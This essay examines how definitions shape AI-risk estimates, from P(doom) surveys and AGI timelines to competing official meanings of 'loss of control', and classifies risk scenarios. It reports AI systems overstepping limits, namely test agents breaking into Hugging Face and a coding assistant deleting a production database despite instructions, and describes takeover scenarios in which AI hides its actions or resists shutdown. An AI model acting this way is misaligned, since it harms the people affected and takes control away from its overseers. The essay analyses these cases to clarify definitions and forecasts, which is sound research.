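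Earlier in the discussion, the institute had pointed out that the groups were still very far apart on a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of people. This is true, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. The concerned group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics' on the narrow definition and 32 times on the wider one, while the difference grew from about 20 percentage points to 31. So the disagreement doesn't come only from the last step between mass death and extinction. However, these results don't cover the commenter's second scenario, in which hardly anyone dies. The institute had also acknowledged that it found takeover difficult to define, and had asked for better proposals. In reply to the objection, it thanked the commenter and said such details would help it define these outcomes in future projects. It particularly welcomed his suggestion of asking whether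 the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to.

The commenter's "quarter" can't be applied to everyone's estimates. If the concerned group's starting figure of 25% covered only a quarter of the probability they gave to catastrophe, the total would be 100%, and they would have to consider some catastrophe certain. The ratio describes one person's expectations, and another person's ratio could be close to one.

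The near-agreement on the third outcome is also hard to interpret. The institute both widened the outcome and extended the deadline from 2100 to 1,000 years from now, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. The sceptics spread their probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group concentrated theirs before 2100. For a government planning the next thirty years, those forecasts are very different, even though the totals of 30% and 40% are close.

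### What a bare P(doom) leaves open

A journalist could accurately report the sceptics' median probability of disaster in this one project as 0.12%, 1% or 30%. The highest figure is 250 times the lowest. The concerned group's equivalent figures range only from 20% to 40%. Comparing the sceptics' 30% with the concerned group's 20% would make the sceptics look more worried. A missing definition therefore makes some people's numbers more ambiguous than others', and readers have no standard correction to apply to all of them.

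The figures that circulated in autumn 2026 have this problem even though most of them explicitly mention extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies:

- Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than 10% within the next decade.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date.
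- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, on the condition that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Williams's figure sounds the most alarming, but his overall probability could be much lower, depending on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is. If he thought there was a 50% chance of one, and that it would remove the risk for those three years, his overall probability would be 35%. Irving's figure has no deadline, so he could expect extinction next year or in three centuries. He and Hubinger could therefore hold identical views about the next ten years, even though Irving's figure is 50% and Hubinger's is 10%.

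News reports can change the period or the outcome that a researcher described. In the text of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger's estimate is for "the next decade", but the summary above it has "this decade". In September 2026 the first phrase meant about ten years and the second about four. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the article quotes Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which also covers futures in which people survive without control.

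If someone gives a P(doom) of 50% without defining doom, we can infer that they consider AI very dangerous in some sense, and asking them again a year later may show whether their concern has grown. But their answer isn't evidence that they disagree with someone who says 10%, because the two may define doom differently.

### AI Impacts' extinction questions

The best-known survey figures come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that has surveyed authors at leading machine-learning venues four times since 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, its lead researcher Katja Grace gives the exact wording of three questions from 2023. They all ask about the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but each describes a different route to it or deadline:

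1. future AI advances cause the outcome
2. human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the outcome
3. future AI advances cause the outcome within the next 100 years

Each respondent answered one of the three questions, chosen at random. Everyone also answered a fourth, about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The median was 5% for every question except the second, where it was 10%.

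These answers are hard to reconcile. Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through AI advances in general. Adding a 100-year deadline should lower the probability or leave it unchanged, and the median stayed at 5%. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody saw more than one version. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Even so, the same reversal appeared in 2022, which suggests that naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

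Grace cautiously concludes from the set of questions that if the typical respondent gives at least 5% to a narrower version of the event, the typical view of the widest version should also be at least 5%. This holds if the random groups resemble each other, and it gives a lower limit even if the questions are not equivalent. The range of opinion is more sensitive to the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

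AI Impacts included "disempowerment" to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. Grace admits that this makes it unclear how much of each answer is about literal extinction, and thinks the fraction may be low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments. Press coverage of the 2023 survey dropped the distinction between extinction and disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that the headlines were variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

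Scientific American also interviewed Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". He also said the questions were unclear about what the hypothetical AI could do and when it would exist. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask.

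Her reply justifies asking about extinction, but it doesn't address the vagueness. A better defence of leaving out the mechanism is that a question about an outcome can deliberately leave the pathway open, just as a doctor can estimate a patient's chance of dying this year without listing every cause. The higher median for the loss-of-control version also suggests that specifying a mechanism would influence the answers. Van Erven's point about the AI's abilities is harder to dismiss, because two respondents who both say 5% may be imagining a slightly better chatbot and a superintelligence, and nobody reading the results could tell.

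Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part for a related reason. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he objected that not every researcher accepts this. Answering a conditional question doesn't commit anyone to believing the condition, but readers may forget the condition and treat the answers as unconditional forecasts.

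Keeping the wording the same allows comparisons over time. AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The definition didn't change, so it can't explain the increase. But the sample may have changed, since only about 10% of those invited replied, compared with 15% the year before. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented.

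Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. The shared wording makes the models' answers comparable with the researchers', but Kauk warns that the models' answers aren't independent judgements and probably reflect training data that includes published expert polls. They therefore add little evidence about the risk itself.

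The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about a similar outcome with an earlier date. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the question was whether advanced AI would cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk at 60–80%, while others considered it low or thought there was too little knowledge to estimate it. If "loss of control" and "disempowerment" mean the same thing here, the professors' answer to the AI Impacts question that has no deadline would have to be at least as high. An answer to that question can't be converted into an estimate for 2050, because a 10% chance with no deadline is compatible with almost any smaller chance before 2050.

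### How the date moves with the definition of AGI

A forecast also assumes a level of AI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares AI Impacts' two definitions of human-level AI. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when machines working without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions concern technical feasibility, so they can be met even if employers don't buy the machines.

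In 2023 the respondents' combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the milestone for tasks by 2047 and of the one for occupations by 2116. The gap is 69 years, though the two events sound almost the same. The order also appears to be wrong. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Portfolio reports that the newer survey gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, which narrowed the gap to 56 years, and that the authors still don't know why it is so large.

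Perhaps people picture separate, well-defined pieces of work when they read "task", and a whole working life of meetings, responsibility and trust when they read "occupation". Whatever the reason, respondents were reacting to the wording as well as to the event it defines. A reader who assumed the wrong one of these two framings could misread the survey's forecast of "human-level AI" by half a century.

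Adamczewski found that people report the tasks date far more widely than the occupations date. He proposes combining the questions into a single estimate, and his reanalysis of the 2023 data gives 2073. This stops people from choosing whichever date suits their argument, but it also hides the inconsistency between the two dates, and few respondents may hold a view close to the combined one. When he looked at whether machines could do all occupations by 2080 or 2100, he found one large group of answers near 0% and another near 100%. He is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement, and he would rather people quote a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than any single year.

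The form of the question also affects the forecasts, though in this case less than the definition does. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and the other half for the probability by a given year. For machines doing all tasks, the first group's median for a 50% chance was 20 years away. The second group's median probability was 30% after 20 years and 50% after 40. Among respondents who gave years, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median from 20 years to 70.

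A third definition comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
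- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert put AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster at 2047. A footnote to the same post describes the question differently, as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system that was better than 95% of lawyers but worse than the best one would meet the main text's standard for legal work but not the footnote's. One that beat everyone but cost ten times as much as a person would meet only the footnote's. The post contains no explanation of the difference. Anyone who quotes 2050 as the year when AI will surpass the best humans is relying on the footnote. The main text's definition is safer to cite, because the institute presents its results as forecasts under that definition.

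The 2050 date also has two conditions that a short quotation would lose. The panel forecast when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could happen some years after a system first qualifies. And the date assumes that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gave 80%. Treating the median answers as one person's views, the overall chance by 2050 is:

80% × 50% = 40%

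The panel's median year for a 75% chance of AGI, again assuming it arrives this century, was 2065. Without that assumption, the overall chance by 2065 is 60%, so the year in which the overall chance reaches 50% must fall between 2050 and 2065. That year is the one to compare with forecasts that don't assume AGI will arrive this century.

Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. This definition is much easier to meet than one requiring 90% of the tasks in every non-physical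 occupation. The surveys reached different people, so the definition may not account for the whole gap, but the results are not a direct disagreement about when AGI will arrive. The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this confusion by having separate questions for "weakly general" and "general" AI, though anyone citing a Metaculus date for AGI still has to say which question it answers.

Another approach defines the technology by its economic effect. In a follow-up to the long-run tournament on existential risks, forecasters considered "transformative AI", meaning any scenario in which world GDP in one year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year. Statisticians could check whether this had happened, and because the comparison is with the previous peak, a recovery from a recession wouldn't count. But GDP alone doesn't show that AI caused the growth, and a system could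 be far more capable than people before it produces any growth.

### Catastrophe "given AGI"

Since people disagree about when AGI will arrive, it might seem enough to ask everyone for the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that it does. The adversarial collaboration shows why this can fail. The institute asked both groups about "powerful AI", meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They almost agreed: the median sceptic gave 90% by 2100 and the median concerned participant 88%. Assuming that an AI catastrophe requires powerful AI, and again treating each group's medians as one person's views, the conditional probabilities are:

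Sceptics: 0.12% / 90% = about 0.13%

Concerned: 20% / 88% = about 23%

The institute asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The institute concedes that its definition of displacement is imperfect, since it would include a future in which people happily choose to follow the advice of AI systems. But a difference of 405 years suggests that the two groups had different machines in mind when they forecast powerful AI. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to cause severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to need people.

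The institute identified the time until AI is far beyond humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement. Assuming powerful AI does not remove that disagreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic gives a 1% chance that AI will far exceed people at everything by 2100, and a 12% chance of catastrophe if it does. A concerned participant gives 80% and 25%. If catastrophe requires such a system, their overall probabilities of catastrophe are 0.12% and 20%, the same as the real medians, but their estimates of how dangerous the system would be differ only by a factor of about two. A sceptic who gave the system a 60% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 0.2% chance if it did, would also reach 0.12% but would disagree with the concerned participant mostly about the danger.

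The disagreement is probably only partly about timing, because the groups also had different expectations about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. To separate these differences from timing, forecasters would need to give one probability of catastrophe for AI that slightly exceeds people in most domains and another for AI that far exceeds them in every domain.

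## Defining loss of control: one term, several official meanings

Unlike "doom", "loss of control" has official definitions. The EU's code of practice for AI developers lists it as one of four systemic risks to assess, and a California law includes it among the safety incidents that developers should identify and report. But the definitions differ on whose control matters and how hard it must be to regain, so the same incident can be a loss of control under one and not under another.

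### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers models that can do many kinds of task. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act and was published on 10 July 2025. The Code defines loss of control as the risks that arise when people lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also quotes the Code's next sentence, which lists possible sources of these risks, including deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

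The word "or" makes this definition broad. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, so it covers a model that people can still switch off but can no longer steer. "Reliably" broadens it further, because a model that ignores one instruction in a thousand might fail that test. The definition sets no minimum for harm or duration, and it doesn't require that control be difficult to regain.

The definition also doesn't specify which humans it refers to. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can reliably shut down every copy, though each copy still follows the instructions of the person running it. Read literally, the definition would cover every such release.

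The Code defines a class of risks rather than an event. That suits a document about what companies should assess, but a forecaster would have to turn it into an event with a deadline, such as people losing at least one of the three abilities over at least one model by 2030.

### The two editions of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". It defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt its behaviour when it acts in unwanted ways. By this definition, someone who can watch a system and switch it off has control of it, even if they can't steer it. Under the EU wording, the same person has lost control because they have lost the ability to direct the system.

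The definitions also differ on whether a model must be outside "anyone's" control. If a criminal gang steals a model and runs it on its own computers, the developer can no longer shut it down, but the gang can. Someone still controls the model, so it doesn't meet a definition that uses "anyone's".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) keeps "outside of anyone's control" but replaces the 2025 condition, that there is no clear path to regaining control, with the condition that regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Each definition covers cases that the other leaves out. Suppose an AI system has spread through a continent's data centres, and everyone knows that switching them all off would stop it, at a cost of trillions of dollars. The path is clear, so this case meets only the 2026 definition. Suppose instead that a system locks out its operators, and nobody knows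 how to get back in until an engineer finds an old access key three weeks later. There was no clear path during those weeks, but regaining control cost little. This case meets only the 2025 definition, and only if it is judged before the engineer finds the key. The probability of loss of control under one definition therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on its probability under the other.

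The newer wording settles whether a scenario can count if regaining control is possible but very expensive. However, it introduces "extremely costly" without defining an amount, and it's unclear whether the cost includes repairs and investigations or only the effort of stopping the system.

These differences probably arise because the documents serve different purposes. A regulator wants companies to notice problems early, while a review of extreme risks can leave minor ones to other chapters. Disagreement between rival groups can't explain the differences, since Yoshua Bengio is the first author of both editions of the Report and is listed on the Code's title page as chair of one of its working groups.

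None of these definitions makes loss of control the same as catastrophe. An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that an irreversible loss of control of some systems "is not necessarily catastrophic". The 2025 edition compares this to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It adds that AI could cause a catastrophe without loss of control, for instance through malicious use. A person could therefore consistently assign loss of control a higher or lower probability than AI catastrophe.

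### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition also separates loss of control into two forms. In the active form, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. They may do this by design, on instruction, or without anyone intending it. In the passive form, people delegate important decisions to AI systems, and those decisions are too fast, complex or opaque for meaningful oversight. People may also stop checking because they trust the systems, and competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

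The earlier test case, in which firms hand decisions to AI until they can't take them back, is a passive loss of control but doesn't quite fit Kasirzadeh's accumulative type.

The passive form does not fit well with the same edition's definition of control. If control is the ability to oversee and halt a system, managers who stop monitoring the system still have it. They lose it only when they can no longer intervene, perhaps because nobody remembers how the work was done without AI. Because this change is gradual, observers might disagree about when it happened.

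A footnote in the 2026 edition limits its chapter on loss of control to the active form and refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for similar passive scenarios. Readers who see only the definition will miss this restriction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the 2026 definition word for word but divides the recoverable cases into "adversarial" and "accidental" ones. The accidental cases include people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose survival skills or can't collectively decide to switch it off. This is the passive form, which the 2026 chapter excludes. Two forecasters could therefore both cite the 2026 definition and give probabilities for different sets of futures.

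### How the Playbook arrived at three degrees

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition that policymakers could use. They collected definitions from AI research and policy, which disagree about how intelligent the AI must be, whether the issue is control or oversight, and whether people could recover. Some writers require a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". A statement from a 2025 meeting of experts in Shanghai covers only systems that pose "catastrophic and existential risks".

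Definitions from other industries did not help either. In car safety, loss of control can mean a rotation that takes a vehicle off the driver's intended path. In the nuclear industry, it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

Stix and colleagues then concentrated on the EU Code and the 2025 Report, because many experts and organisations had helped shape both. Even these two differ on whether loss of control has already happened. In one of their examples, a coding assistant deleted a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The incident fits the Code's wording because the user had failed to direct the assistant reliably, but it doesn't fit the Report's because people could easily regain control.

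They found no usable consensus among the definitions, so they looked at the scenarios that researchers describe. They searched 130 works for passages that explain in causal detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept a passage if it fitted at least one of the definitions in the Code, the Report, the senators' bill and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with wording close to the Report's. This left 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate what the outcome would cost.

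They describe each scenario along two dimensions. Severity is how many people it affects and how badly. Persistence is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. If the harm is a row of falling dominoes, persistence measures the difficulty of stopping the row partway, and standing the fallen pieces up again doesn't come into it. They used economic cost to estimate both, on a scale from 0 to 100:

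score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

Each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The 12 scenarios run from $30 billion, which scores 71, to $550 trillion, which scores 100 and stands for human extinction. From this plot the team derived three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
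- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The boundary between the first two is about $1.4 billion. The team took it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and adjusted the figure for inflation. The same assessment used a threshold of $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If an AI system hacked a power grid and did $500 million of damage to it, the incident could count as a national-level event under the original rules but only as a deviation in the Playbook.

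Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded, four are strict and none is a deviation. Stix and colleagues infer from this that the term "loss of control" shouldn't cover deviations. The inference is weak, because they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and few such works would include a detailed scenario of a deviation such as a chatbot making an unwanted purchase. Their argument from the Code is better. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and a deviation such as one deleted database is unlikely to meet those criteria.

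Each scenario also has the same score on both of the plot's axes, because the team used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the evidence behind the three degrees is a ranking by cost.

### Starting from control itself

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that researchers often discuss losing control without first saying what control is, and they include the Playbook in this criticism. They define control as the ability to set and get goals. The goals must be attainable and require action, and whoever sets them must be able to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, which would happen anyway, or the result of a fair lottery, which depends on chance.

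Being in control in this sense has four requirements:

- the ability to set goals and change them
- a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening
- enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way
- parts whose own goals fit those of the whole

Control can fail through any of these, and people can lose it without an AI system gaining it. If courts receive too much fake evidence made with AI, judges may be unable to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI system has resisted anyone. Air Canada lost some control over its prices when its chatbot gave a discount against company policy. Chin and colleagues conclude that loss of control scenarios have existed for a long time. The definition also allows the opposite case, in which people can't direct an AI system but still reliably get the food, health and company they want.

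On this definition, the probability of "loss of control by 2030", with no further details, is 100%, because such losses have already occurred. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, and a forecaster who specifies both can ask a question that isn't already settled. The chance that one company loses control of its prices is very different from the chance that humanity loses control of its food supply.

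Two other papers define loss of control from the standpoint of whoever is responsible for the system. Barrett and colleagues follow safety engineering, where control is lost when a system comes to operate outside its safety constraints. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adapts a definition from Yampolskiy, in which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. Under this second definition, a gang's theft of a model would count as loss of control if the developer could no longer steer it, even though the gang could.

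### One breach under nine readings

Whether a real incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition used. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents it was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and OpenAI moved to contain them on 20 July, when it found they were probably responsible.

The classifications below are this report's interpretations of the definitions, not rulings by the bodies or researchers who wrote them. They assume that the containment worked and that the breach cost far less than a billion dollars.

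| Definition | Is the breach a loss of control? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice, read literally | Yes | OpenAI was unable to direct the agents reliably |
| Code of Practice, limited to systemic risks | Doubtful | The effect on the EU market would have to be significant |
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | OpenAI could shut down its own agents |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | Regaining control was not extremely costly |
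| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | The agents went beyond the scope their operators intended |
| Stix and colleagues | No, a deviation | The cost was below $1.4 billion |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes for both companies, no for humanity | Hugging Face failed to keep intruders out, and OpenAI failed to keep its test within bounds |
| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | The agents broke a basic safety constraint by entering another company's systems |
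| Uuk and colleagues | Yes | The developer failed to predict or steer the agents |

The two readings of the Code matter most in practice because they come from the same sentence. A company that reads it literally would treat the breach as loss of control, while one that follows the Playbook's interpretation might not.

The "no" for the 2025 Report is also less certain than it looks. OpenAI had the technical means to halt its agents during the attack, but it didn't identify their role until a week after the attack had ended. The Report's definition of control doesn't specify whether an ability counts when whoever has it doesn't know it is needed. If it doesn't count, OpenAI lacked control for several days, and the answer depends on whether there was a "clear" path to regaining it before anyone had looked for one.

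Suppose two forecasters had been asked in June 2026 for the probability of loss of control by the end of the year, one using the Code's literal wording and the other the Report's 2026 wording. The breach would have settled only the first forecaster's question. Their probabilities would have been only partly comparable. A model that is outside anyone's control, and extremely costly or impossible to bring back under control, is also one that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down. For the same model and deadline, the probability under the Code's literal wording must therefore be at least as high as under the Report's. A forecaster who gave the Report's event 2% could have given the Code's event anything from 2% to 100%.

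### Whether the degrees repair the term

The Playbook's degrees make some conversations clearer. Someone who calls the Hugging Face breach a deviation acknowledges that the agents did something wrong without suggesting that nobody could stop them. Stix and colleagues worry that applying "loss of control" to small incidents will make people sceptical of the larger danger, and a separate word for small incidents should reduce that risk. The degrees also let a speaker specify which part of an official definition they mean, since the Code's literal wording covers all three degrees and the Report's mostly covers the upper two.

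They are much less useful for assigning probabilities. Bounded loss of control covers outcomes from those costing $1.4 billion to those just below human extinction, and the largest cost is nearly 400,000 times the smallest. A forecaster who gives it a 30% probability might be thinking of a week of disruption at banks or of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

Some futures fit none of the degrees. A harmless program that nobody can ever delete is too persistent for a deviation and not damaging enough for the other two. An AI system that kills a million people in an hour, and that anyone can then switch off, is too severe for a deviation and too easy to contain for a bounded loss. Neither gap could appear on the plot, because it gave every scenario the same score for severity and persistence. Stix and colleagues also excluded human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature.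 Many people would consider it the clearest possible example of losing control if humans survived comfortably but could never again direct their own future. That loss would be permanent, so it couldn't be bounded, but it wouldn't be the maximum damage that the strict degree requires.

Later papers have not settled on the Playbook's terms either. Gruetzemacher builds on the idea of a taxonomy but replaces the degrees with his own classes. Chin and colleagues instead start from goals. Uuk and colleagues describe the degrees but choose a different definition for their own study, and they summarize bounded loss of control as having low persistence, whereas the Playbook describes it as difficult to contain. Three papers are a small sample, but all cite the Playbook and none adopts its degrees as its main scheme. Anyone compiling a common glossary would still have to choose between the degrees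 and these other schemes.

The boundaries could be improved. Stix and colleagues say that they are not meant to be exact and expect finer categories to follow, especially within the bounded range. Scoring persistence separately, for example by the number of days until people could stop the harm, would make it possible to plot the two examples above. But the Code and the Report would still refer to different events, however the degrees are drawn. A forecaster who wants a comparable number would do better to omit the term and specify which people lose the ability to do what, to which systems, for how long, and with how much harm.

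## Dividing 100% among named scenarios

When people divide 100% among a fixed list of scenarios, they can't raise one figure without lowering another, and everyone's figures refer to the same names. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried this with specialists in AI risk in August 2020. Users of two forecasting sites later did it with Aaronson and Barak's five futures. In both cases the names overlap or leave gaps, so the percentages need interpretation even though they add up to 100%.

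### The 2020 survey of researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 of them (56%) replied. The respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had occurred, and then give the probability of each of five scenarios. A sixth option, "other scenarios", was for everything else. The five were:

- "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book of that name: a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of "complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what people value.
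- Part 2 of "What failure looks like", an essay by Christiano: developers accidentally train multiple AIs to seek influence. Once these are capable enough they fail catastrophically, and humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of the same essay: AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals people care about, and people permanently lose some influence over the future. This excludes cases where "Superintelligence" or Part 2 also occurs.
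- War: developments in AI exacerbate a war between humans, and the war causes an existential catastrophe that would not have happened without them. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear or AI-enabled weapons.
- Misuse: one or more actors cause an existential catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI. This excludes misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI.

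The exclusions prevent some double counting, but they don't cover every pair. Suppose two states at war give AI systems command of their armies. The states' own nuclear strikes kill most people, and the AI systems then take permanent control from the survivors. War and Part 2 both describe some of this, and the wording gives neither priority. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged problems with mutual exclusivity and recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt", as indications of which scenarios researchers find most plausible. They also thought that naming a scenario after Bostrom's book, which describes many scenarios, was probably a mistake.

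The condition at the start was also ambiguous. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 in a world without AGI, if an AGI with the right goals would have prevented it. The team replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have said so in the instructions, and one respondent remembered being unsure about this.

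This changes what the 100% refers to. Suppose a respondent gives war 20% of the catastrophes that AI helps cause, then remembers to include those AI could have prevented. If the respondent thinks the two groups are equally likely and puts the second under "other", war drops to 10%, although the respondent's view of war hasn't changed.

### What the researchers answered

The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, and 20% for "other". Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that no named scenario stood out. It also reports that people tended to worry slightly more about their own field. Those in policy gave higher figures for war and misuse, and those in technical work for technical failures, but the difference was only about 10% against 15%.

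Respondents disagreed widely, even though the medians are similar. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and another quarter were at or above 20%. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave at least three scenarios 10% or less each.

Individual answers were, on average, 9 to 18 percentage points from the mean, depending on the scenario. If the respondents had split evenly into six camps, each certain of a different option, the average distance would have been about 28 points. The actual distances were therefore roughly a third to two-thirds of what complete polarisation would have produced. The respondents also weren't very sure of their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds for a fair die).

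These shares assume that a catastrophe has happened, so multiplying a share by the probability of catastrophe gives the overall probability. According to Astral Codex Ten, the respondents' median estimate for the probability of catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers from 0.1% to 100%. A person who gives war a 10% share and catastrophe a 10% chance puts the overall probability of catastrophe through war at 1%. The same 10% share would mean 0.01% for the least worried respondent and 10% for the most worried.

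### Why the medians do not add up to 100%

The six medians add up to somewhere between 70% and 82.5%. Nobody made an arithmetic error. A median is the middle answer to one question, and the middle answers to several questions usually come from different people. In an invented example, three researchers each divide 100% among three scenarios:

| | Takeover | War | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
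| Researcher 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 33% | 37% | 30% | 100% |

Each researcher gives 70% to a scenario that the other two consider unlikely, so no median is as high as 70%. Medians can also add up to more than 100%. If three people each split their probability evenly between two of three scenarios, and each leaves out a different one, every median is 50% and the total is 150%.

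The missing 18 to 30 points in the survey are therefore not the probability of some further scenario, which the "other" option already covers. Scaling the medians up to total 100% would not help either, because the result might match no respondent's opinion.

Adding medians can also give a misleading total for a group of scenarios. Three of the five scenarios, "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like", involve AI systems with the wrong goals gaining influence at people's expense. Their medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when the team added up each person's three answers first, the median of those totals was 50%. A reader with only the separate medians would conclude that these researchers considered such scenarios less likely than the alternatives combined, when the typical respondent thought the two about equally likely.

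Means don't have this problem as long as everyone answers every question and each person's answers total 100%. The means in the survey were 15% to 18% for the five named scenarios and 25% for "other", so they total between 100% and 115%. The total can exceed 100% because the team asked respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the means may not all come from the same people. Means are also more sensitive than medians to extreme answers. If one of 75 respondents changed an answer from 10% to 70%, the mean would rise by 0.8 percentage points and the median might not change.

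The mean probabilities for the six options are close to an even split of about 17% each. Few researchers divided their probability evenly, but they favoured different options, so their answers averaged out to nearly equal shares.

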